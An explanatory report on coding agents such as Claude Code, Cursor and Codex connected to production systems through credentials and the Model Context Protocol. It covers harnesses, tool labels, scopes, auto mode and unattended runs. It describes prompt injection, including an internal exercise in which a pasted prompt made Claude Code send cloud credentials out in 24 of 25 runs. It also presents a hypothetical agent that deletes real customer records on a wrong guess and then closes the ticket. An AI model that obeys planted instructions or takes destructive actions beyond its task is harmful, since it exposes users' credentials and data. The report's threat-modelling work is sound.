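# Coding agents with access to production systems: Claude Code, Cursor and the Model Context Protocol

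## What coding agents are and what counts as production

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to take on software, the program executes them, and the model uses the results to choose what to do next. Programmers use these agents to find bugs, write new features and run tests, and increasingly to operate the systems their code runs on. The best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which SpaceX bought in 2026. Many teams connect coding agents to databases, cloud accounts and ticket queues. An agent with this kind of access can repair a live service without supervision, but it can also delete the service's data.

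### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces more text. It cannot open a file or start a program on its own. Everything it works on has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in and produce at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI cut the window in Codex from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens in July 2026 because the higher limit had caused unexpected billing problems. The smaller window still holds about 200,000 words, more than most novels. Many companies have far more code than that, so an agent has to search for the parts it needs.

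A model acts through tool calls. It outputs a structured request, for instance to run a command or update a ticket, and the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries it out. The harness also holds the settings and applies permission rules, such as a rule that a person must approve certain commands first. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains that a model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to rebuild the context every time from the standing instructions, the user's task, and a record of earlier tool calls with their results.

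Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing checkout test. The harness sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model first outputs a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the result, which shows that the code gives 99.9 for a 10 per cent discount on a price of 100, when it should give 90. The model then calls a tool to search for the discount function, and another to read the file that contains it. With the file in its context, the model can find the fault, which is that the code divides the percentage by 100 twice. It outputs an edit that removes one of the divisions, and the harness changes the file. The model calls for the tests again and they pass. It then outputs a message to the programmer with no tool call, which ends the loop. In total, the model has run six times and the harness has carried out five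 tool calls.

The loop itself takes very little code. Valente, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, built a deliberately small coding agent named Ark, whose loop is 18 lines long in a program of 1,471. With gpt-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, Ark solved 8 of 10 software maintenance tasks. That is a small test, and the tasks came with the project. More telling, perhaps, is that two free models which Valente tried earlier in development did poorly, often failing to keep to the required format or to produce usable changes. A good deal of an agent's ability comes from the model, then, while the harness sets what that ability can touch. (Valente uses "agent" for the surrounding program alone. The word here covers model and harness together.)

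Ark also restrains the model in two ways, one much stronger than the other. The model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, requiring it to read a file before changing it. This makes the fault rarer, but the model doesn't always follow the instruction. The list of tools is a firmer limit. Ark offers five: listing files, reading them, searching them, running the tests, and finishing with a proposed change. The harness has no code for anything else, so a request to send an email would fail. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex give up much of this protection to be more useful. Each lets the model run terminal commands, which can do nearly anything the user's own account can do unless something else stops them.

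### Production, credentials and the threat model

A production system is a live system that customers or staff depend on, such as a shop's website or the database that holds its orders. A test system is a copy that programmers can break with little harm. Many companies keep several copies, including a "staging" system that closely imitates production, where they test changes one last time before they go live.

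A system can count as production even if it isn't labelled that way. If a staging database contains real customer records, it may take only an hour to rebuild after a deletion, but a leak from it harms the same people as a leak from the live database. Customers never see an internal ticket queue, but it counts as production because support staff cannot work without it. Some teams set up their code repository so that any change to the main branch goes live automatically, which means that permission to edit files on that branch is also permission to change production.

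Even running the failing test can destroy production data. If the shop's test settings mistakenly point at the real order database, and the tests begin by emptying the tables they use, the first tool call deletes the orders, even though it looked like the most harmless of the five.

Read access lets a process view data, while write access also lets it create, change or delete data. In the discount example, only the edit needed write access to the code. Reading also carries risks, because whatever an agent reads enters the model's context. With a commercial model, that data normally goes to the servers of the company running the model, and it can include a customer's address or a password left in a file.

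In most systems, whether an agent can read or write depends on its credential, which is a key, token or password that makes the system accept a request as authorised. A database that receives a valid token does not usually check whether a person or a program sent it. If an agent uses an engineer's token, its commands carry the engineer's full authority, and the log may well show the engineer's name. Developers' machines also tend to hold credentials in settings files or in the memory of an open terminal, where a process running under the same account can often read them. An agent may therefore have access that nobody consciously gave it. Teams also grant access deliberately, for example by connecting a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which an AI application discovers and calls outside tools.

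Security engineers use a threat model to describe what they want to protect, what could harm it and by which routes. For the shop's order database, a conventional threat model might list thieves with stolen passwords and an employee who types the wrong command. Giving a coding agent access to that database adds two threats, the agent's own errors and prompt injection. In prompt injection, instructions planted in material that a model reads divert it from its user's task.

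### The products

Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the Claude models it uses. The tool started in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and now also has desktop and web versions. The web version runs on remote machines, so the user doesn't need to be at a computer. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*, describes building a small photo tool by phone on the way to a conference, and switching to Claude Code for web after having problems with Codex.

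Cursor began as a code editor with AI features and now also comes in command-line and cloud versions. SpaceX closed its purchase of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, on 14 August 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX renamed the app Grok Build on 30 November, a name it also uses for its own terminal tool. Most of the published incidents and measurements predate the new name, so this report uses "Cursor".

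The app kept its harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). That harness now also powers the SpaceX terminal tool, and *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) lists models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers (those who let anyone download their models) among those the tool supports. The harness and the model are separate parts that buyers can combine in different ways, so when a Cursor agent running a Claude model damages something, the model's name alone explains little. The harness may have let through a command it should have stopped, or somebody may have left a powerful credential where the agent could use it.

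OpenAI's Codex is the usual comparison. It runs in the terminal, on the desktop, on phones and in the cloud, where a task continues after the user shuts the laptop, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), an account of the company's developer conference on 29 September. OpenAI also announced at the conference that it was making the Codex harness open source, so outsiders can read how Codex handles a tool call. Valente points out that Anthropic and Cursor do not disclose their implementations, so outsiders have to rely on those companies' documentation and on how the products behave.

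### From completing lines to running for hours

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as GitHub's Copilot, offered to complete the line or function a programmer was typing, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of the spread of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, reports that they moved into everyday practice in the first half of 2025. An agent could take a description of a task and produce a complete pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for others to review. When OpenAI opened the cloud version of Codex in May 2025, most tasks took between one and thirty minutes. Agents can now run for hours, and one person can run many at once. 凤凰网科技 reported that the interface SpaceX released with the new name can handle dozens or even hundreds in parallel. Cursor says its product has gone from "completing the next few lines of code"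 to doing work that people hand over to it.

Most professional programmers now use agents, though surveys disagree about how often. JetBrains Research (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026 and found that 90 per cent used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68 per cent daily. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37 per cent of respondents reported using AI agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14 per cent in 2025. Among developers, the figure was 40 per cent. A few months of growth might explain part of the gap between the surveys. They also drew on different respondents, and JetBrains Research counted agents "in one form or another", so the figures are best read as approximate.

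Many coding agents sign their work, so researchers can measure their use in public code without relying on anyone's memory. *Agentic Much?* looked for these signatures in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22 and 29 per cent had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. An earlier version, covering 129,134 projects, had put the range at 16 to 23 per cent. More recently, Amplifying (2026), which keeps a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 newest public pull requests and found an agent's signature on 17.8 per cent of them, in data to 1 December. Both counts miss agents that leave no signature. They also exclude private code, where most companies keep the software that runs their production systems.

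Comparing the products is harder still, because each company publishes a different measure. Claude Code accounts for 83 per cent of the 225.8 million contributions that Amplifying could attribute to an agent. But Amplifying counts Codex in pull requests, each of which may bundle many smaller changes, and warns against reading the shares as a ranking. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By the end of September OpenAI was reporting over 35 million, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), but this includes users of ChatGPT Work, a sister product for office tasks.

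The available figures for Claude Code and Cursor are for revenue. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million between the closing of the purchase and the end of September, 凤凰网科技 reported from the company's securities filing. That is equivalent to roughly $4.6 billion a year. None of these figures measures how many agents have credentials for a live system.

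## How a coding agent reaches a team's tools

An agent that can only edit files and run tests cannot look up a bug ticket or a customer's order. These are kept in separate services, and before MCP the maker of an AI application generally had to write a connector for each service it supported. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as a shared format for these connections. A company that writes one MCP server for its issue tracker can offer it to users of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

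### From a list of tools to a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, which for a coding agent means the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to the agent as tools, and despite the name it may run on the programmer's own laptop. For each server, the host creates a client that handles only that connection. MCP's *Architecture overview* uses the example of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The editor creates one client when it connects to Sentry, a service that collects error reports, and another when the user adds a server for local files.

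Before the model can use a server, the client requests a list of the server's tools. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the section of the specification on this process, includes the example of a tool named "execute_sql", described as "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner", a Google database. Its schema requires two text arguments, a region and a query. SQL, the standard language for database requests, can delete records as well as look them up.

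The host combines the tool lists from all its servers and puts the definitions into the model's context with the user's task. The model chooses tools mostly based on these definitions, so whoever writes a description influences what the agent does, and an attacker can exploit this by writing a malicious one. Definitions also use tokens even if the model never calls the tools. Hosts with many servers can save space by loading a definition only when a task seems to need it.

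Suppose the model outputs a call to "execute_sql" with a query that counts yesterday's orders. The host applies its permission rules, finds which server offers the tool, and passes the call to the client for that server, which sends it on. The server runs the query using a database credential and returns the count as text. The host adds this text to the context, and the loop continues. The model never contacts the server itself and doesn't need to see the credential.

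When a call fails because its arguments were wrong, such as a date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation, so that the model can correct the call and retry. A database's refusal to run a forbidden query can reach the model in the same form, as text to act on.

The input schema offers limited protection. For a narrow tool, such as one that adds a comment to a ticket, the schema describes nearly everything the tool can do. But the schema for "execute_sql" accepts any text as a query, so a command to delete the whole order table passes the check as easily as a count of yesterday's orders. To block the deletion, somebody has to limit the database account that the server uses, or write a rule into the server or the host.

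### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the same machine as the host. The client launches it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output, an arrangement the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls stdio. The operating system normally gives the subprocess the same permissions as the programmer who started the agent. A server installed only to fetch weather reports could therefore open the programmer's private files unless a sandbox prevents it.

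A local server can also act on systems beyond the laptop it runs on. If its settings contain the address and password of the live order database, any changes it makes there affect live orders.

A remote server runs on other machines, often those of the company whose service it offers, and the client sends it messages over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The server can use what the agent sends it and whatever the agent's token gives access to, but it cannot open files on the laptop.

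Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, a local server should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice usually means variables that the programmer or the host sets before the server starts. Remote servers should use OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

Suppose the programmer at the online shop connects the agent to the team's issue tracker for the first time. The client's initial request has no token, so the server rejects it and tells the client where to find the authorization server, which issues tokens for the tracker. The client opens the authorization server's login page in a browser. After the programmer logs in and approves the access, the authorization server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client then attaches the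 token to every later request.

A token of this kind is valid at only one MCP server. The specification requires each server to reject tokens issued for any other server and forbids it to pass on the tokens it receives, so a dishonest ticket server should not be able to use its token to reach the company's files. Tokens also have scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read" and "files:write". A server can omit tools that the token's scopes don't cover from its tool list, so if the token allows only "files:read", the model receives no definitions of the write tools.

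However, scopes tend to grow. When a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the server should reply with the name of the missing scope, and the client then requests a new token. Under the specification, the client asks for the new scope along with all those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. But a client that began with read-only access and gained write access for one task will also keep that access afterwards, since nothing in this procedure removes it.

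MCP does not require any of this. Authorization is optional in the specification, and a developer can publish a remote server that answers anyone. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connection once for a whole organisation, so that employees have it from their first login. This saves employees effort and probably makes settings more consistent, but it also means that someone can start an agent without knowing which systems it can change. The Model Context Protocol specification includes the principle that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and it is not clear that an administrator's consent satisfies it.

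### The July 2026 revision

MCP's maintainers name each version of the specification after its date. The fifth, 2026-07-28, changed how clients and servers talk to each other more than any earlier revision. Previously, a client had to begin with a handshake to exchange version numbers and feature lists with the server. A remote server could then issue a session identifier, which the client repeated in every later request and which tied the client to the machine that had issued it. The new version removes the handshake and the session identifier. Each request now carries its own version number and feature list, so any copy of the server can answer it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, developers had asked for this because it makes large services easier to run.

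As a side effect of the change, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished database transaction, now returns an identifier that the model has to include in the next call. In the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, the maintainers say they found this more powerful than hidden session data because the model can see the identifiers and combine them across tools. But a model can also mix up identifiers, or pass on one that it found in somebody else's text. The specification therefore advises developers of servers that require a login to check on every call whether the caller may use the identifier, but doesn't make this mandatory.

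A server can also stop in the middle of a call to ask the user a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", the example in the release candidate post. It returns the question in place of a result, and the client sends the call again with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed the feature in the release announcement because Supabase's tools could use it to confirm a query that would delete data. This gives control of the check to the people who understand the database best. However, it only works if the host can show questions and somebody is there to answer them, and there may be nobody when an agent works overnight.

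The revision's authorization changes mostly close gaps. If the reply to a login names the authorization server that sent it, the client must now check that this is the server it expected, which prevents an attacker from passing off one server as another. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at a different one. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, describes these changes as refinements of established practice. They make tokens harder to steal or misdirect, but don't limit what an agent can do with a token it properly holds.

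The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists three features that new software should avoid: Sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model; Roots, which lets a client tell a server which folders to work in; and Logging. The maintainers have deprecated these and an older method of registering clients with an authorization server, but all four will keep working for at least twelve months.

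The people who build hosts and servers still make most of the decisions about safety. The specification states that a human "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but in specifications "should" allows exceptions, unlike "must". Hosts "should" also ask users to confirm sensitive operations, show them a tool's inputs before sending them, and keep a log. Servers "must" check their inputs and control access, but a server can still answer calls if its developer has ignored this requirement. Akamai, which sells security services, argues that the revision removes some old risks, including session theft, but leaves developers to build the important security boundaries themselves. SecurityWeek reported a similar view, that the servers people build on the new version are becoming more exposed, rather than the protocol itself.

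### Read-only and destructive labels

Since March 2025 a server has been able to attach labels to its tools, which the specification calls annotations. Four of them describe behaviour:

| Label | What it tells the host | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | The host should assume it can change things |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite | The host should assume they may |
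| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | The host should assume it does |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content | The host should assume it does |

A host can use the labels to decide when to ask for approval. It might run read-only tools without asking and show a warning before destructive ones.

MCP does not enforce the labels that servers give their tools. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, and the protocol has no way to detect this. The specification requires hosts to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each host decides which servers to trust. When colleagues proposed the labels, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) recounts this in a March post and warns developers that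 the labels "aren't enforcement." It advises developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

The labels can still be useful. A company that writes its own servers has little reason to mislabel them, and accurate labels can spare its staff many approval prompts. The cautious defaults also help. But many servers come without labels, hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and most hosts trust any server a user has installed. The maintainers knew of no host that let users filter tools by label. The closest feature in use was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17 per cent of its users had switched on.

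Even an honest developer can't label some tools well. The "execute_sql" tool, for example, can run a harmless count or a deletion, but it has the same label for both. The developer has to mark it as destructive, so a host that follows the label will ask for approval before every count, and people who see the same prompt fifty times a day may stop reading it. The developer could instead split the tool in two and connect one half through a database account that can only read, so that the database enforces the read-only label. The Model Context Protocol group working on labels still lists as an open question whether a label should be able to change from one call to the next.

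### A bug ticket from start to finish

An ordinary repair shows how these pieces work together. A support worker at the online shop files a ticket because some customers cannot pay, and a programmer asks the coding agent to deal with it. The agent reads the ticket and finds in the error log that checkout stops whenever a customer's postcode is blank. It then queries the database and finds 340 customers with no postcode on record, nearly all of whom registered before the shop made the field compulsory. The agent changes the code so that checkout asks for a missing postcode, runs the tests, opens a pull request and adds a comment to the ticket.

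The team in this example tracks issues in Atlassian's Jira, logs errors in Sentry and keeps its code on GitHub. Other teams' setups will differ.

| Step | Server | Credential | Reads or writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Atlassian's, remote | OAuth token for the programmer's Jira account | Reads |
| Read the error log | Sentry's, remote | OAuth token for the programmer's Sentry account | Reads |
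| Query the order database | A database server on the laptop | Database password from the server's environment | Reads |
| Change the code and run the tests | None, since the harness has its own tools for this | The programmer's account on the laptop | Writes to the local copy |
| Upload the change and open a pull request | GitHub's, remote | OAuth token for the programmer's GitHub account | Writes |
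| Comment on the ticket | Atlassian's, remote | The same Jira token as in the first step | Writes |

The last column records what the agent did, which is often less than the credential allowed. The Jira token had to permit writing so that the agent could post a comment at the end. If the programmer approved both the read and write scopes at the start, the agent could already have changed or closed tickets when it only needed to read one.

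The database is the most serious case, even though the agent only counted customers. If the programmer set up the server with a read-only account, the agent could at worst have read too much. If the programmer reused the password that the shop's own software uses to record orders, one wrong query could have deleted those orders. Both set-ups return the same count of 340 and look the same in the table, and the agent works equally well with either until something goes wrong.

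Opening a pull request changes the repository but not the live shop, because a colleague still has to accept the change. But the agent needs write permission for the repository to upload the change, and that permission generally covers the main branch too, unless the team has protected it. If changes to the main branch go live automatically, the GitHub token is therefore also a credential for production.

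Some risks arise only when an agent combines tools. An agent that has read customer records in one service and can write comments in another could put a customer's address in a ticket that far more people can see. Neither tool would be at fault, and no label on either would have warned of the risk. The maintainers of MCP write in their post on labels that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session.

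### The same systems without MCP

The agent could have done the whole job without MCP. GitHub and the large cloud companies publish command-line tools, which usually save a credential on the developer's machine after the first login. Databases have similar programs. The agent can run all of these, normally with the developer's saved credential.

An agent may therefore still be able to reach a database after the team disconnects the database's MCP server. If the password is still in a settings file and the database's command-line program is still on the laptop, the agent can connect that way. MCP's safeguards don't apply to that connection. The terminal command has no label, and the confirmation that Supabase wants to add to its MCP tools would not appear. The account's permissions, any harness rules for terminal commands, and any sandbox would still limit the agent.

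The maintainers of MCP accept much of this. In the post on labels, they write that planted instructions can lead to data theft whenever an agent has unrestricted use of the terminal, whether the terminal tool came through MCP or was built into the host. In their view, MCP adds to the risk by making it easy to combine tools from several servers. They have an interest in this argument, but it seems right, since the damage depends on the credential, not the format of the request.

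MCP calls are easier for a company to control than terminal commands, because each call has a fixed structure, with a tool name and separate arguments, whereas a terminal command is free text and may contain a whole program. Since the July revision, each HTTP request also carries the tool's name in its header, which network equipment can read without opening the message. A company can route its agents' remote calls through a gateway that allows "get ticket" and blocks "delete project". Terminal commands are harder to filter this way, because commands with different names can have the same effect.

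### How much agents use MCP, and for what

The official software kits for building MCP clients and servers get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement. That is evidence of wide use, but automated systems often download the same kit each time they build a program, so the count is a poor guide to how many agents there are or what they do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied MCP tools in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). The study covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Most came from GitHub and the rest from Smithery, a directory of servers. Stein used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them by the kind of work they support and by what they do. "Perception" tools read data, "reasoning" tools analyse it, and "action" tools change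 something outside the model. As a check, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model's choice among these three categories 81 per cent of the time.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the sixteen months. (A chart caption in *How are AI Agents used?*, the AI Security Institute's blog post about the study, gives the starting figure as 24 per cent.) Much of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer.

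"Use" in this study means downloads, which Stein acknowledges are a rough measure. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They count installations, whether or not an agent ever called the server, and they leave out remote servers, such as Atlassian's and Sentry's in the example above, which need no installation. Stein also had to treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with seven tools that write and three that read therefore adds seven uses to "action" and three to "perception", even if the agent only ever reads. Clicking through a website to look something up also counts as action, because it involves operating a browser.

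The figures are better evidence of what developers want their agents to be able to do than of what the agents have done. Stein suggests they may mostly reflect tools that developers are trying out. The figures probably also overstate the share of software tools somewhat, since IT tools made up 80 per cent, not 90, in Smithery's own usage counts, which include remote servers.

Atlassian runs its own remote server, so it can count actual calls. In August 2026 it reported more than a million monthly users and over five million tool calls every working day. Nearly a third of the calls, or roughly 1.6 million a day, were writes, such as creating a ticket or changing its status. These figures come from a post Atlassian wrote to promote its own product. They also cover more than coding agents, since 44 per cent of the users were not on software teams.

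A third is compatible with Stein's much higher figure of 65 per cent, because an agent may have many tools that write and still use most of its calls to read. The agent in the example read from three services before it changed anything outside the laptop. Most of Atlassian's writes are presumably small and easy to reverse, but they change live systems that staff depend on, and by the summer of 2026 agents were making more than a million of them a day.

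## A process that acts and a chatbot with more context

The agents that make these changes run on the same language models as ordinary chatbots, often with the same connectors. For security, the main difference is what happens to the model's output. Describing a coding agent as a chatbot with more context, one that can also see the code, the tickets and the database, leaves this difference out.

### Three ways to use the same model

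In a chatbot with retrieved documents, ordinary software searches a collection of texts and puts the best matches into the model's context before the model answers. The model outputs text, which the software displays. An assistant that uses the shop's staff handbook to answer questions about refunds works this way. Adding documents, or a nightly copy of the orders, improves its answers but does not let it change anything.

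A watched assistant is a chatbot that can call tools while its user sees the calls and can stop them. The harness carries out the calls, but the work happens in short rounds, each starting with a message from the user and ending with a reply. In the strictest version, no call runs until the user approves it.

The harness keeps an agent process running in a loop without waiting for anybody, whether or not anybody is reading along, until the model ends the loop or the process reaches a limit.

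| | Chatbot with documents | Watched assistant | Agent process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does with the output | Displays it | Displays it or runs it | Runs it until the task ends |
| What the next step waits for | The user's next message | The user's message or approval | The result of the last call |
| Where a person can reliably stop a harmful change | Before acting on the answer | Before or during the call | Before the process starts |

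Two other definitions of an agent are broader, and neither depends on whether a person is present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which would include the watched assistant. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) requires a connection to a language model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools that affect the surroundings.

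Product names are a poor guide to which arrangement is in use. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), found that 60.3 per cent of turns in Codex and 21.9 per cent of turns in ChatGPT used at least one external tool in the week before 11 June 2026. (A turn is everything the system does between one user message and the end of its reply.) In many turns, then, people were only talking to the agent, and in a fair number they had the chatbot do things. A single Claude Code window can also change from a watched assistant to an agent process when the programmer turns off the permission prompts and leaves it to run.

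### The argument for a difference in kind

The argument that an agent process needs separate treatment in a threat model has four premises:

1. A chatbot's answer changes a system only when a person acts on it.
2. A harness carries out an agent's output directly.
3. Each result shapes the next action, so an error can build on itself before anyone looks.
4. The process can use credentials that live systems accept.

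If all four are true, an agent process can do harm without any further human act once it has started.

If a member of staff asks a chatbot how to tidy up the records of the 340 shop customers with no postcode, it might wrongly answer that they are old test accounts and supply a query that deletes them. The employee would still have to log in to the database and run the query, and might notice the real names first. An agent with write access can make the same mistake and run the query immediately. The database reports success, and the checkout errors stop because no remaining account lacks a postcode. Both results enter the model's context and make its guess look more plausible, so it may then remove the code that handled blank postcodes and close the ticket.

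The agent can also use results to correct errors, as when a failing test led it to the fault in the discount code. But this only works if the result reveals the mistake, and a database reports a successful deletion even when the agent has deleted the wrong data.

A chatbot's bad command does nothing until somebody runs it, and somebody has to run every further command too. An obvious objection to this first premise is that people run commands they haven't read, and a careless person is clearly a weak check. But an agent can skip even that check after the first step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to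 an outside address. The agent did everything after that one paste, and it sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

The second objection is that chat products now act too. The claude.ai website also runs code and calls connectors, and the approval step is disappearing from such products. An update of 22 October to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces the same default for most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans. In auto mode, a separate model called an action classifier allows or blocks each tool call before it runs, replacing most approval prompts. This is a good objection to sorting products into chatbots and agents, but the argument is about how a product is set up. A chat window that can write to the ticket queue without waiting for its user is an agent process, so a company that bans coding agents and permits chatbots may still be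 allowing what it was worried about.

A deployment script, which copies new code to the live servers, also acts unattended with powerful credentials, and it can be hard to distinguish from an agent from the outside. Canale and Soulis, who built a tool to find unapproved agents on company computers, write that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. In their small test on one workstation, two detection rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin as an agent.

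A script's steps are fixed in advance, so an engineer can read it, try it on a test system and expect the same steps in production. An agent's steps don't exist until the model outputs them, and they depend on whatever it has read by then. If a file is missing, a well-written script stops with an error, whereas an agent may look for another way to finish the task. Fixed steps can still be wrong, and scripts have deleted plenty of data, but a reviewer can find the bad line before the script runs. An agent's steps can't be reviewed in advance, so the reviewer can only check its instructions and access.

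The last objection is that approval prompts put a person back in the loop. If somebody reads each prompt, the coding agent is a supervised assistant and the conclusion doesn't follow. However, Anthropic says users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, and it suspects that many do so by reflex. The company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Human oversight therefore depends on a setting and on somebody's attention, and either can change during a task.

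### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

The vendors also sell ways to run agents with no user present. The simplest is to run Claude Code "headless", meaning a script starts it with a prompt and collects the output, with no interactive window.

Scheduled tasks need less technical work. In Anthropic's cloud version, which used to be called routines, a user saves a prompt with a list of repositories and connectors. The task can run on a schedule, at most once an hour, or in response to a GitHub event or a request from another program, such as a monitoring tool that has detected too many errors. It runs on Anthropic's machines by default, so the user can close their laptop.

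A new task includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes some, and the agent can use them to read and write. Its actions through them appear under the user's name. Runs normally start in auto mode and pause for a person if the classifier keeps blocking calls or a rule requires approval.

Two of the rules changed during 2026. In May, Anthropic's documentation described runs with no approval prompts, so the pauses make that rule stricter. The rule on branches became looser. In May, a run could push code only to branches whose names began with "claude/", unless the user lifted the restriction. The agent still uses such branches by default, but the saved prompt can now direct it elsewhere. Anthropic refers users who want a firm limit to GitHub's branch protection.

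The list of past runs can be misleading because a run counts as successful if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent could not do the work. Someone who only glances at the list in the morning might not notice that a repair was never made.

Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run on the user's own computer, with access to its files. They run only while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake. If the computer is asleep at a scheduled time, the app starts one catch-up run later, so a task scheduled for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. Users can avoid stalled runs by choosing "always allow" when a permission prompt appears. Later runs then skip most of those prompts, and the approval covers future calls until the user revokes it.

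Cursor introduced a similar feature in March 2026. Cursor's *Automations* describes cloud agents that start on a schedule or after an event, such as a Slack message, a new error in Sentry or an incident in PagerDuty, which alerts on-call engineers. Connecting an MCP server to one of these agents gives the agent every tool on that server. The agent can run with its creator's authorisation or with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. A service account makes it easier to tell afterwards whether a person or an agent made a change, though it doesn't necessarily have less access.

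Cursor reported in early 2026 that agents working autonomously in cloud virtual machines had created 35 per cent of the pull requests it merged into its own product. Cursor sells coding agents, so it is hardly a typical company.

### Subagents and memory

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. It has its own context window and reports back when it finishes. One subagent might search the error logs while another reads the code, which saves time and keeps the raw logs and code out of the main agent's context. Using subagents also makes the work harder to follow, because the main conversation may show the user only their reports.

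The heaviest users have taken up subagents fastest. On 29 June 2026, Cursor found that 81 per cent of its power users used them, against 15 per cent of users in the middle band. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10 per cent of Codex users run three or more separate agents at the same time at some point each week. Someone running five agents can check their work afterwards but can't watch all their tool calls as they happen.

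Memory carries information from one session to the next. Ark, the small research agent, has none because Valente keeps its record of tool calls only until the run ends. Among commercial products, Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions, named CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Cursor's automations can, by default, write notes for later runs of the same automation to read.

If an agent has memory, its errors can compound over days. If the shop's agent records on Monday night that accounts without a postcode are test data, Tuesday's run starts with that claim in its context, but without the evidence that might have shown it was wrong. Memory can also preserve text planted by an outsider, and Cursor advises caution with memory when an automation handles untrusted input.

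### How long agents work without intervention

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled, which made the sessions more varied, and because people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work tasks.

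*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. On average, the agent took 4.3 minutes, 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls to complete a request. Half the requests needed two tool calls or fewer, and one in a hundred needed at least 113. At the average pace, an agent makes a tool call about every 24 seconds, so a user who leaves for five minutes misses about a dozen.

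Daily totals are much larger. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work, according to Johnston and colleagues. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible because hours from agents running in parallel are added together. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, so these figures reflect heavy use rather than ordinary practice.

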